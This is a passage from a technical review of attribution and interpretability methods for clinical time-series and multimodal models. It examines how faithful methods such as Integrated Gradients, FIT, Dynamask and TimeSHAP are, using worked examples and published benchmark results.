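One remedy is to use the patient's own first result as the baseline for both visits. A and B then both get (0, 8), and C gets (0, 0). But a model that used only the latest level, *f* = 10(*x*<sub>2</sub> − 1.0), would produce the same three maps, so a doctor still couldn't tell whether the model had responded to the rise or to the high level.

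Rezaei and Liu (2024), in *Explanation Space*, propose changing what the map scores. They rewrite the record as its first value followed by the differences between neighbouring values, and put a small layer in front of the model that turns the differences back into the original values. The model itself stays the same, and any attribution method can now score the differences. With a baseline of 1.0 and no change, the two models give:

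| Patient | Model that uses the rise: starting level, rise | Model that uses the latest level: starting level, rise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 8 | 0, 8 |
| B | 0, 8 | 8, 8 |
| C | 0, 0 | 16, 0 |

This is much better, because the rise now has its own score and we can tell the two models apart from the maps for patients B and C. Patient A's map still fits both models, so a doctor who saw only that patient could wrongly conclude that the model tracks change.

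### A rhythm has no location

Frequency is even harder to show with scores for single time points, because it is a property of the whole signal. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023), in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*, call such properties latent and report that attribution methods systematically fail to show them. An extended version of the study, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), describes ten experiments on simulated signals. In four, the class depended on a short characteristic shape at the beginning, middle, end or a random position. In the other six, it depended on the frequency, phase (how far the wave is shifted in time) or amplitude of the strongest wave. The researchers trained six kinds of network and applied attribution methods including Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME and KernelSHAP.

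The maps could highlight the short shapes, but they were not interpretable when the class depended on a latent property such as frequency. Poor accuracy does not explain this for the frequency and amplitude tasks, where all six networks scored above 90%, compared with 62% to 93% on the short shapes. On the phase task, two networks were barely better than chance, so they had learned little for the maps to highlight. None of the ten experiments tested a trend.

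A small network built by hand makes the reason clearer. Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025), in *Time series saliency maps*, designed one to separate slow waves of about 1 Hz (one cycle per second) from fast waves of about 4 Hz. One channel lets through only frequencies below 2.5 Hz and the other only those above. Each channel then sets negative values to zero and averages over time. For a wave of amplitude *a*, which the filter multiplies by *b*, the channel's output is

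$$\frac{ab}{\pi}$$

Now take a 4 Hz wave with *n* time points and a filter that passes all fast frequencies unchanged. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the time point *x<sub>t</sub>* a score of

$$\frac{|x_t|}{2n}$$

Every crest and trough therefore gets the same high score. The scores add up correctly to *a*/π, but the map is a row of identical stripes, and the reader has to notice that their spacing is what matters. If the recording starts a fraction of a second later, all the stripes move, although the output is the same.

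Many medical signals are of this kind. Schröder and colleagues mention gait sensors and the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Neurologists describe an EEG largely by its frequency bands, from delta (0.5–4 Hz) to gamma (30–45 Hz). A slowed background rhythm is a sign of many brain disorders, but it can't be seen at a single time point. Similarly, a wearable sensor has to record many steps to show that a patient's steps have become slower or less regular.

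### Scoring the frequencies

Kechris and colleagues apply the same trick as Rezaei and Liu to a wide range of transformations. If *T* turns the signal into components *z*, such as the strengths of its frequencies, Integrated Gradients can follow a straight line in *z* and turn each step back into a signal before running the model:

$$\phi_i=(z_i-z'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(T^{-1}(z'+\alpha(z-z'))\big)}{\partial z_i}\,d\alpha$$

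Frequencies need complex numbers, which require a slightly longer formula. For the hand-built network, the whole score falls on 1 Hz for the slow wave and on 4 Hz for the fast one. This matches how the network works but doesn't prove that it is selective. A network that responded to any rhythm would get the same map for the 4 Hz wave, because a frequency missing from both the signal and the baseline always scores zero. Testing for selectivity would require running the network on a 1 Hz wave.

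They also explained a network that estimates heart rate from a wristband's optical sensor. In one example with an error below one beat per minute, the map highlighted the heart's frequency and its double. In another, with an error of 27 beats per minute, it highlighted frequencies unrelated to the heart, which suggests that the network had relied on interference such as arm movement. Deleting the 3% of frequencies with the highest scores changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, compared with 10 for the top 3% of time points. This comparison slightly favors the frequency map, because deleting a frequency alters the entire recording, while deleting 3% of the time points leaves the rhythm with a few gaps. It still shows that a few frequencies can compactly describe what the network uses.

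Kechris and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen transformation will produce clean-looking maps that mislead. For a seizure detector, they split the EEG into statistically independent sources, because each electrode picks up a mixture of brain activity, muscle activity and electrical noise. The source with most of the epileptic activity scored highest. Rezaei and Liu suggest choosing the transformation automatically by a measure such as sparsity, meaning how few components have high scores. That seems risky, because a map with few high scores can still misrepresent how the model reached its output.

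*EEG-Xplain* (2026) scores a frequency band directly. It removes one band from one electrode's signal, uses the filtered signal as the baseline, and adds up the Integrated Gradients scores over time. These scores always sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the original and filtered signals, so running the model once on each signal would give the same number. Comparing the two outputs is occlusion applied to a rhythm, and it is easy to explain to a neurologist.

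Time-point scores may contain more information than their usual display shows. *EEG-PRISM* (2026) converted the scores of four attribution methods into frequencies, using simulated EEGs in which each class had its own frequency band. The band with the highest total score was almost always the right one. This suggests that the display by time point was at fault, but the test was easy. *On the Necessity of Multi-Domain Explanation* (2025) points out that methods with a baseline tend to favour high-amplitude frequencies, because these differ most from the baseline. If the right band is also the strongest in the signal, a method could find it even if its scores reflected little about the model.

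Averaging can also make the maps look better than they are for individuals. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression, the methods were much more consistent once the researchers averaged the maps of short EEG segments by brain region and frequency band. These averages covered many people, so they describe group differences and cannot explain one patient's prediction.

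### Many variables at once

With several variables, methods can fail even when the right answer is a set of cells. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) gave the standard early demonstration in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*. They generated artificial tables with 50 variables and 50 time points, and marked the class by adding a constant to certain cells or subtracting one. Depending on the dataset, the informative cells were in a box in the middle, in a box that moved from sample to sample, at a few time points or in a few variables, among other layouts. Combining the layouts with seven kinds of background signal gave 70 datasets. The researchers compared ten attribution methods on four network architectures, and reported only models with an accuracy above 95%.

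The methods generally identified the right time points but not the right variables. When one variable mattered at a given time, almost every variable at that time got a high score. In many cases the ranking was little better than random, and the network's architecture mattered more than the attribution method. When Ismail and colleagues gave the same tables to an image network, which treats time and variables alike, the maps were fairly accurate. The maps were also good for time-series networks that received a single variable. The researchers concluded that the methods do not properly separate time from variables when both are present, but did not explain exactly why.

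Their remedy, temporal saliency rescaling, works on top of any attribution method:

1. Mask all variables at one time point, recompute the map, and add up how much all the scores change. Repeat this for every time point.
2. For time points above a threshold, mask one variable at a time and again add up the changes.
3. Multiply the time point's total by the variable's total to get the score of the cell.

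With one convolutional network for sequences and the box in the middle, this raised the plain gradient's combined score for precision and recall from 0.33 to 0.40, where 1 is a perfect map. With the moving box, the score rose from 0.23 to 0.34. These gains are real but leave most of the problem unsolved. The method is also slow, since step 1 alone would need 2,016 new maps for the intensive-care table in the first section.

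The multiplication can also introduce errors. In the published formula, step 2 masks a variable at all time points, so each variable has one total for the whole record. If only lactate at hour 2 and blood pressure at hour 10 matter, and they matter equally, lactate at hour 10 and blood pressure at hour 2 would get the same high score as those two.

Rescaling doesn't help with trends either, because the result is still a score for each cell. In *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) observe that the usual methods treat every time point as a separate feature and ignore the order. Integrated Gradients itself never uses the fact that hour 3 follows hour 2, so the order can affect its scores only through the model.

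### Patterns in place of cells

A more ambitious reply is to stop scoring cells and describe the patterns that the model has learned. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's internal activity from a few entries of a large dictionary. Each entry has a short list of variables and up to four windows of time, which they call islands. The method leaves the original model unchanged and works as follows:

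1. **Lay out the model's activity.** The model turns each measurement from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care into a list of numbers. The method places these lists in a table with a row for each variable and a column for each hour, and marks the empty cells.
2. **Measure each entry's activity.** The dictionary has 1,280 entries. Each reads at most five variables and produces one activity value per hour.
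3. **Find the islands.** A small network fits four bell-shaped windows to each entry's activity. With centre μ and width σ, a window has the form

$$g(t)=\exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

4. **Keep the strongest.** Of the 5,120 windows, the method keeps the 128 with the most activity for their length and suppresses everything outside them.
5. **Rebuild the table.** Each entry may contribute to only three variables. Training makes the rebuilt table as close as possible to the original.
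6. **Select what matters for the prediction.** With the dictionary fixed, another small network learns to give weight to about 64 windows. The prediction should stay nearly the same when only these remain, and should change when they are missing.
7. **Name the entries.** A language model receives an entry's three variables, its association with death and a set of example patients, and writes a clinical label.

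In one patient who died, an entry for kidney function was active around hour 20, another around hour 33, and one for coma around hour 46. This sequence is far closer to how a doctor would describe the patient's course than a table of coloured cells is.

But an entry's definition cannot include the direction of a change. The kidney entry at hour 20 uses urea, creatinine and urine creatinine, and is labelled "Chronic Kidney Disease with Azotemia". The one at hour 33 uses urea, creatinine and urine volume, and is labelled "Acute Kidney Injury with Oliguria". Chronic and acute disease differ largely in whether the values are stable or rising, and the labels get this distinction from the language model's reading of example patients. An entry may well respond to a rise, since the activity of the model being interpreted can reflect earlier hours. To check, one could flatten the rise in a patient's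 record and see whether the entry's activity falls.

### How well does the dictionary do?

Yeo and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, two public databases of intensive-care records from the same hospital, with 28,626 and 46,140 stays. Five models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and a stay of more than seven days. To compare the dictionary with attribution methods, they converted its output into cell scores, altered the highest-scored cells and measured the average change in the prediction, where a larger change is better. They preferred to replace each value with the same patient's nearest other measurement of that variable, but also tried deleting the value or replacing it with the median of the training patients. Each table entry gives the dictionary's result, then the best competing method's.

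| Model | Nearest value | Deletion | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | **0.086**, 0.063 | **0.197**, 0.191 | 0.092, **0.100** |
| Transformer, pretrained | **0.076**, 0.054 | **0.071**, 0.069 | 0.071, **0.086** |
| HyMaTE | **0.097**, 0.062 | 0.118, **0.143** | **0.099**, 0.098 |
| BAT | **0.043**, 0.037 | 0.074, **0.100** | 0.038, **0.071** |
| STraTS | 0.016, **0.071** | 0.067, **0.252** | 0.015, **0.106** |

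The dictionary beats attribution for four of the five models on the preferred test, but for only two with deletion and one with the median, all by small margins. The claim that it is more faithful therefore depends heavily on the replacement value. The dictionary does consistently badly for STraTS, a network that repeatedly averages each cell's activity with a mixture of other cells, which blurs the differences the dictionary needs. Replacing the averaging with a more common design nearly tripled the dictionary's score for predicting death, to 0.044, but Integrated Gradients still scored 0.048.

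The islands contribute almost nothing to these results. In the transformer that predicts death from MIMIC-III data, removing them lowered the score only from 0.149 to 0.145. Letting each entry use many variables lowered it to 0.061, so most of the score depends on keeping the lists of variables short. Without the islands, however, the entries were active almost evenly over the 48 hours, and the explanation could no longer show when something happened. The islands therefore make the explanation more readable, but there is very little evidence that they make it more faithful.

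There is better evidence that the entries as a whole affect the model's predictions. Removing the 26 highest-ranked entries changed the predicted risk of death by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.10 for entries removed in random order. The dictionary was also fairly repeatable. When Yeo and colleagues retrained it with different random seeds, 77% of matched entries shared at least two of their three variables. It kept most of its faithfulness score on later patients, though these came from the same hospital.

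Some entries are odd. One for severe acidosis includes a type of insulin, perhaps because diabetic patients often have acidosis and take insulin. Another, for stable circulation, includes a heart-failure marker that none of the example patients had been tested for.

Four experienced clinicians rated 30 of the labels, with averages between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. They saw the same variables and example patients as the language model, so their ratings show that the labels fit the examples, but not that the model uses the concepts the labels describe.

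The clinicians also compared written explanations for 50 patients. A language model wrote one from the dictionary and one from Integrated Gradients, with access to the patient's full record both times. By majority vote, the results were:

| Question | Dictionary better | Integrated Gradients better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies clinical concepts | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| Useful for deciding what to do | 23 | 9 | 18 |
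| Faithful to its source | 4 | 4 | 42 |

The last question was whether the text matched the scores or entries it was based on, not whether those scores or entries matched the model. The clinicians' agreement on individual patients was close to chance for the first and last questions and only slightly better for the other.

Most of the advantage on concepts seems to come from the labels. Yeo and colleagues repeated that comparison with a language model as the judge. The dictionary had beaten Integrated Gradients by 33 to 15 with labels, but the result was 24 to 23 without them. When a language model first grouped the Integrated Gradients scores into concepts for each patient, Integrated Gradients won by 39 to 11. A language model can turn cell scores into an account of rising creatinine and failing kidneys that reads better than the dictionary's. However, the language model may have found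 the rise in the patient's record, whether or not the risk model used it.

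## What goes wrong when the model makes a new prediction at every time step?

In intensive care, monitoring software recalculates a patient's risk every few minutes, so the doctor sees a curve instead of a single number. The doctor may want to know why the risk has changed as well as why it is high. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis risk of 50%, which is good news if the risk was 90% before and alarming if it was 10%. An attribution map of the latest prediction does not account for the change from the earlier one.

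The sheer number of maps is another problem. The circulatory-failure network that Yadav and Subbian studied makes 2,016 predictions in a seven-day stay, and most attribution methods produce a full map for each of them:

$$2016\times(2016\times 231)=938{,}843{,}136$$

That is about 939 million scores for one patient and one output class. This network uses only measurements up to the moment of prediction, so roughly half the scores should be zero, but that still leaves about 470 million.

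### Combining the maps

There is no agreed way to combine so many maps, and the obvious ways can all mislead. Suppose the predicted risk is the rise in lactate since the previous step,

$$f_t=x_t-x_{t-1}$$

where *x* is the excess over a normal value and the baseline is zero. If the lactate at 10:00 is 2 above normal, it gets a score of 2 in the 10:00 map and −2 in the 10:05 map. Adding the maps gives it 0, even though the model uses nothing but lactate. Adding the absolute values gives 4, which hides the fact that the two effects are opposite. Keeping only the current column of each map gives 2, which hides the comparison with the previous value. Sums also favour old measurements, because the first column can get credit in all 2,016 maps and the last column in only one.

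Researchers tend to average attributions in whichever way suits their purpose. *Real-time machine learning model to predict short-term mortality in critically ill patients* averages Shapley values by hour within each admission and then across all admissions, to show the 24 hours before death. These averages can't explain why the risk rose for one patient, because they describe a group.

### Fourteen methods and two patients

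Yadav and Subbian took their task from the HiRID-ICU benchmark, with 23,643 intensive-care stays for training and 5,069 for testing. About 4.7% of the 2.44 million test predictions were positive. Their network is a small, 28,600-parameter version of CrossFormer, a transformer for time series. They blocked each prediction from using data from later time steps. The network reached an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.90 for the benchmark's much larger transformer.

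They then applied 14 attribution methods to two patients, each with a complete seven-day record and more than one period of circulatory failure. For methods that produce a map for each prediction, they compared the maps at two neighbouring time steps, 199 and 200 for one patient and 1,099 and 1,100 for the other.

| Methods | Maps per stay | What Yadav and Subbian saw |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Sequential Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepLiftSHAP, GradientSHAP | One per prediction | Large changes within five minutes, with almost all credit on the current step |
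| Occlusion, augmented occlusion, feature ablation, feature permutation | One per prediction | Large changes within five minutes, noisy maps, and scores influenced by later observations |
| Temporal Integrated Gradients | One | Credit concentrated on one or two variables, at a nearly constant level |
| FIT | One | Abrupt jumps over time |
| RETAIN | One | A narrow range of scores, with high ones only after failure had begun |
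| Dynamask, ExtremalMask | One | Smooth scores that rise towards the onset of failure |

They conclude that the last two methods, which learn a mask over the patient's record, are more reliable for this kind of task. The evidence is thin, because they judged the maps of two patients by eye and did not test whether the highlighted cells affected the predictions. The comparison is also uneven, because a method that produces a single map for the whole stay can't fail a test of whether the maps at steps 199 and 200 agree.

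Some of the large changes may come from how the maps are laid out. If a network uses only the latest lactate value, its map highlights the lactate cell in column 199 at step 199 and the one in column 200 at step 200. The two maps share no highlighted cell, although the network did the same thing both times. Labelling the columns by their distance from the prediction ("now", "five minutes ago") would make the maps identical.

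The choice of time steps may also matter. Both patients were already in circulatory failure at the chosen steps, but the task is to predict failure only in patients who are not yet in it. The network presumably had no training target at those steps, so its output there may be erratic for reasons unrelated to the attribution methods.

The influence of later observations is more clearly a fault. The network shouldn't be able to use later columns, so covering a value from 11:00 should not change the prediction at 10:00, and that value's occlusion score should be exactly zero. If it isn't, either the network is using later values or the attribution software has mixed up the outputs of different time steps. Changing the 11:00 value and checking whether the 10:00 prediction changes would show which.

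RETAIN's result has little bearing on the CrossFormer network because RETAIN is a separate predictive model, and its attention weights (the weights it gives to different visits and variables) explain only its own predictions. Even that explanation is doubtful, since *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* cites evidence that attention weights can change a lot without affecting the predictions.

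### Should the map be smooth?

Yadav and Subbian expect neighbouring maps to be similar because a patient's condition rarely changes much in five minutes. But the maps are supposed to explain the network, whose only input is the record, and the record can change abruptly when the patient's condition does not. Suppose a patient's lactate rises steadily from 1.8 at 6:00 to 4.2 at 10:00, but is measured only at those two times. If the software carries the last value forward, the record stays at 1.8 until 9:55 and jumps to 4.2 at 10:00. A network that relies on lactate will then raise its risk estimate suddenly, and a faithful score for lactate will jump with it. A map that rose gently from 8:00 onwards would look more like the patient's illness, but it would be wrong about the network, because the input showed no rise before 10:00.

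A network may respond abruptly even when the record changes gradually. The definition of circulatory failure includes a threshold of 65 mmHg for mean arterial pressure, and a network may well have learned a similar threshold. A fall from 66 to 64 mmHg could then change both the prediction and the attribution map.

An attribution map that gives most of the credit to the current step can be faithful for similar reasons. A carried-forward lactate value appears in every later column, so the network can read it from the newest column. The map then highlights a cell in which nobody measured anything, a problem that Kim and colleagues also describe. Recent values may also matter most. In *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, Enguehard (2023) studied a network that predicts death in hospital from 48 hours of data. Masking the last 12 hours turned every positive prediction negative,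 while masking early hours had little effect. One could test the CrossFormer network by replacing everything except the newest column with normal values. If the prediction hardly changed, the nearly empty maps would be faithful.

Sharp changes in attribution are more suspicious when neither the record nor the prediction has changed much. Even then, the network may have switched from relying on one variable to relying on another, as with the two spots on the X-ray. Yadav and Subbian intend their maps for developers debugging a model, who need to see such switches.

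### FIT: what changed the prediction just now?

Feature Importance in Time (FIT) scores a new measurement by how much of the latest change in the prediction it accounts for. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, define the score of measurement *i* at time *t* as

$$I_{i,t}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1}\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p_t\,\|\,p_{t-1,i}\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The new prediction is *p<sub>t</sub>*, the prediction from the earlier data alone is *p<sub>t−1</sub>*, and the prediction from the earlier data plus measurement *i* is *p<sub>t−1,i</sub>*. To compute *p<sub>t−1,i</sub>*, FIT repeatedly fills in the other new measurements with realistic values from a generative model and averages the resulting predictions.

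Suppose the risk rises from 10% to 50%. The first term is then 0.51. If lactate alone would have raised the risk to 40%, the second term is 0.02 and lactate scores 0.49. If heart rate alone would have left the risk at 10%, heart rate scores 0. If blood pressure alone would have lowered it to 5%, blood pressure scores −0.32, because it moves the prediction further from the final 50%.

FIT avoids impossible patients to the extent that its generative model is accurate, and it addresses change directly. But a fall from 90% to 50% also gives a first term of 0.51, so the score doesn't show whether the patient is getting better or worse. FIT also covers only immediate effects. If a drug given now raises the predicted risk three hours later, FIT doesn't attribute that rise to the drug. A later method, WinIT, adds up such delayed effects over a window of time.

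The abrupt jumps that Yadav and Subbian saw follow from the formula. When the risk is high but steady, the first term is zero, and no measurement can score above zero. FIT will therefore highlight the moment of deterioration but nothing during the hours of failure that follow. This makes it reasonable for explaining what changed but poor for explaining why the risk is high.

This also affects how well FIT does in tests. Tonekaboni and colleagues simulated data in which the relevant variable depends on a hidden state, and counted as important only the moments when that state changed. FIT came first. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* used a harder version of the same experiment and counted the relevant variable as important at every step. Its own method came first, Integrated Gradients second, and FIT did much worse.

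### Learned masks

Dynamask, the method introduced in that paper, searches for a small part of the record that is enough to reproduce the model's predictions. Each cell gets a mask value *m* between 0 and 1. A value of 1 leaves the measurement alone, and a value of 0 replaces it with an average of the same variable at neighbouring times. The mask *M* minimises

$$E(M)+\lambda_a\,\big\|\mathrm{sort}(M)-r_a\big\|^2+\lambda_c\sum_{t,i}|m_{t+1,i}-m_{t,i}|$$

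The first term is the difference between the predictions for the masked and the original record. The second encourages the mask to keep a chosen share *a* of the cells, because *r<sub>a</sub>* is a list in which that share of the entries are ones and the rest are zeros. The third penalises jumps in the mask over time. One can also search for the smallest *a* that keeps the error below a chosen limit.

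This solves the problem of combining maps, because *E* adds up the errors from all the predictions and the result is a single mask. It also gives short explanations. In the simulated data, where a third of the cells mattered, Dynamask marked 32% as important and Integrated Gradients marked 87%.

The jump penalty is optional, and the paper describes it as a prior belief or a preference of the user. It can make the map less faithful. Take one variable at three time steps, set *a* to one third, and suppose the model uses only the middle step. The correct mask is (0, 1, 0). If the error term is strong enough to hold the middle value at 1, and the outer two values are both *s*, the two penalties add up to

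$$2\lambda_a s^2+2\lambda_c(1-s)$$

This is smallest at *s* = λ<sub>c</sub>/(2λ<sub>a</sub>). With equal weights, each of the two steps that the model ignores gets a score of 0.5. The penalty alone makes the resulting map look like a gradual build-up and decline, which a doctor may find convincing.

The replacement values cause two more problems. If lactate has been at 6 for two days, its local average is also 6, so replacing a value with that average changes nothing, and lactate can score zero even if it is the whole reason for the high risk. An average over neighbouring times can also include later measurements. Suppose mean arterial pressure is 70, 70 and 40 in three successive hours. The average around the second hour is 60, so replacing the second value raises the predicted risk for that hour. The second value then seems important only because the pressure fell an hour later. Averaging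 only over past values would give 70, so the replacement would have no effect. Dynamask offers this option, but even then it fits one mask to the predictions of the whole stay, so a doctor could not have seen the same mask while the patient was deteriorating.

ExtremalMask, Enguehard's method, learns the replacement values too. A second network, NN, proposes them, and the method minimises

$$\lambda_1\|M\|_1+\lambda_2\|\mathrm{NN}(X)\|_1+E(M)$$

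The first term keeps the mask small, and the second keeps the replacements close to zero, which is the population average for standardised data. The aim is to handle patterns that extend over a long time. If a signal has regular spikes, for example, the network can replace one spike with another, and the mask can then show that this spike was not unusual. ExtremalMask has no jump penalty, so something else must explain why its maps for the two patients are smooth.

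Enguehard tested ExtremalMask on intensive-care records from MIMIC-III by replacing the 20% highest-scored cells with the patient's own average for each variable and measuring how much the predictions changed. ExtremalMask scored 0.118, compared with 0.098 for the best older method. A version that replaced masked values with zero scored 0.116, so most of the improvement seems to come from comparing patients with the population instead of with themselves, and very little from learning the replacements. A version whose replacements used only past values scored slightly higher, at 0.122, so avoiding future data did not lower the score in this test.

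Neither kind of mask shows the direction of a feature's effect. A mask value of 0.9 for blood pressure could mean that blood pressure raised the predicted risk or lowered it. Enguehard says this limitation matters for healthcare.

### TimeSHAP: fewer, larger pieces

*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) adapts Shapley values to recurrent networks, which read a record one step at a time and carry a summary forward. Ordinary SHAP changes only the current input and leaves that summary alone, so it can't attribute any of the prediction to earlier steps. TimeSHAP replaces values throughout the record with averages from the training data. It separately scores whole time steps, whole variables, and the individual values of the most important variables at the most important steps.

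To save time, it first groups old steps together. It splits the record into an older and a newer part, computes the Shapley value of each, and looks for the longest older part whose value is close to zero. In a network for detecting bank fraud, this left about 10% of the record to examine in detail for positive predictions. The newest event accounted for 41% of the score on average, so explaining the current input alone would have missed more than half of the score. However, old measurements with opposite effects can cancel out and be grouped together, which hides their individual effects.

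TimeSHAP explains one prediction at a time. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends it to every prediction during an intensive-care stay. Each explanation uses only the data available at that point, but the method again produces a large number of maps. *DynSurvX* (Nguyen and Guilloux, 2026) first scores each variable as a whole, then divides only the important ones into time intervals. This took 41 to 80% less computing time than a method that scores intervals for all variables. It has the same weakness as TimeSHAP's lumping, because a variable with opposite effects at different times may score too low overall to be divided into intervals.

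### How the methods compare

Most of these methods did best on at least some tasks in the paper that introduced them, but they rarely kept that lead in later comparisons. When Tonekaboni and colleagues removed the 50 highest-scored measurements of patients whose risk of death had changed sharply, the network's AUROC fell by 0.133 with FIT, 0.056 with Integrated Gradients and 0.032 with RETAIN, the smallest drop of the eight methods. For a network that predicts ventilation and drug treatment, FIT did worse than Integrated Gradients. In the paper that introduced Dynamask, it beat FIT on MIMIC-III. Enguehard later found problems in Dynamask's original code, and Dynamask did no better than Integrated Gradients in the new comparison.

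Yeo and colleagues recently compared these methods with their own autoencoder, which scored higher on most models. The table gives the results of their nearest-value test, in which a larger change in the prediction is better.

| Model | Integrated Gradients | Dynamask | WinIT | TimeSHAP | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.009 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.051 | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
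| HyMaTE | 0.049 | 0.012 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| BAT | 0.031 | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| STraTS | 0.067 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

Integrated Gradients ranks first for every model. Kim and colleagues also found that it typically outperforms newer methods at explaining changes in continuous predictions. These results make it hard to justify preferring learned masks for their smoother maps, as Yadav and Subbian do.

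The masks may be somewhat better than the table suggests. Dynamask is designed to find cells that are sufficient for the prediction, but the evaluation measures whether those cells are necessary. In the infection alarm with two redundant positive tests, the smallest sufficient mask keeps only one test. Deleting that test leaves the alarm on, so the mask would score zero even though it correctly found a sufficient cell. Records full of carried-forward copies have a lot of this redundancy.

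Other tests put Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage. *TIMING* points out that many earlier comparisons removed all the top cells at once. If one cell raises the risk by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, removing both leaves the risk unchanged, even if both scores were right. *TIMING* removes cells one after another and adds up the sizes of the changes, which gives 0.6 here. The ranking of methods depends on such choices, so the table doesn't show which method is most faithful in general.

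### Explaining the change itself

To show a doctor why the risk has changed, one can explain the difference between two predictions directly. *DeltaSHAP* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) computes signed Shapley values for only the newest measurements by comparing the prediction with and without them. *Delta-XAI* also includes older data. For methods such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, with a fixed baseline, one can subtract the earlier attribution map from the later one, and the differences add up exactly to the change in the prediction. This doesn't work for Dynamask, because its scores don't add up to the prediction.

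If the model uses a moving window of recent data, the change in predicted risk has three parts: the effect of new measurements, the changed effect of those that remain, and the loss of those that have dropped out. Suppose the risk is the sum of the last three hourly lactate values divided by 20, and the values are 6, 2, 2 and 2. The risk falls from 0.5 to 0.3 between the third and fourth hours. With a baseline of zero, the new value adds 0.1, the two middle values change nothing, and the loss of the 6 subtracts 0.3. The patient's lactate was the same in both hours, so the risk fell only because an old high value left the window. The attribution map for the fourth hour gives all three values in the window a score of 0.1, which does not show why the risk fell.

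## What do attribution scores miss when several kinds of data are combined?

Suppose a model condenses a scan into a number *a* and a clinical note into a number *b*, each 1 if it points to a disease and 0 if it doesn't. The model could multiply the two numbers or average them:

$$f_{\text{product}}=ab,\qquad f_{\text{average}}=\frac{a+b}{2}$$

For a patient with *a* = *b* = 1, both models output 1. With a baseline of 0, Shapley values and Integrated Gradients both assign 0.5 to the scan and 0.5 to the note under either model. But suppose the note belongs to another patient. If we remove it, the product falls to 0 and the average only to 0.5. Because the two explanations are identical, the doctor can't use them to work out how much of the prediction remains without the note.

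Other contribution scores have the same limit. *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) measured the information each input alone provides about the output. The measure gave each input about 50% whether the output was the sum or the product of the inputs, so it did not distinguish the two cases.

### Scoring pairs

The missing quantity is the interaction, which was −1 for the infection alarm with its two redundant tests. For the scan and the note, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 under the product and 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0 under the average. With more than two inputs, the interaction of a pair can depend on which other inputs are present, so the Shapley interaction index averages over them. For *M* inputs, with *v(S)* for the output when only the inputs in *S* are present, it is

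$$\phi_{ij}=\sum_{S\not\ni i,j}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{2\,(M-1)!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\big]$$

The 2 in the denominator divides each interaction into two halves, φ<sub>ij</sub> and φ<sub>ji</sub>. Subtracting an input's halves from its Shapley value leaves the input's own effect, φ<sub>ii</sub>. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues, in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, apply the index to whole modalities and report the share of the model's behaviour that comes from interactions:

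$$\text{InterSHAP}=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}|\phi_{ij}|}{\sum_{i,j}|\phi_{ij}|}$$

The table includes the alarm for comparison.

| Model | Shapley values | Own effects | Interaction | InterSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, *ab* | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Average, (*a* + *b*)/2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| Alarm, min(1, *a* + *b*) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | −1 | 33% |

All three models have the same Shapley values, although one needs both inputs, one adds them, and one needs just one of the two. The sign of the interaction also matters, but InterSHAP uses absolute values, so it would not distinguish inputs that reinforce each other from inputs that duplicate each other.

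Wenderoth and colleagues tested InterSHAP on artificial data. A network's score was 0.2% when one modality held all the information, 39% when both held the same information, and 98% when the label depended only on the combination. With random labels, the score was 58%. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network has learned anything useful by combining its inputs.

InterSHAP needs one model run for each set of modalities, which means 4 runs per patient for two modalities and 16 for four. It shows how much the scan and the note interact, but not which part of the scan interacts with which word. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) computes the index for every pair of an image patch and a word. With 49 patches per image, a ten-word question gives 490 pairs and 2<sup>59</sup> (about 600 quadrillion) possible sets of patches and words. MultiSHAP samples 128 of these sets at random, which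 takes 70 seconds per image on a laptop. Each pair's score uses only the sampled sets that leave out both the patch and the word. These are at most about a third of the sample, so each score is an average of about 40 differences at most.

One experiment applied this method to a model that diagnoses rare genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. In one patient whom the model correctly diagnosed with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, positive interactions made up 54% of the total and fell on the eyes and the groove above the upper lip, both relevant to the syndrome. In a misdiagnosed patient, the figure was 46%. The average over 500 images was 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from pure noise, so it is hard to know how much of these maps is signal. The text was only a question about the diagnosis, so the experiment did not test how a model combines two sources of evidence about a patient.

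### How much do clinical models combine their inputs?

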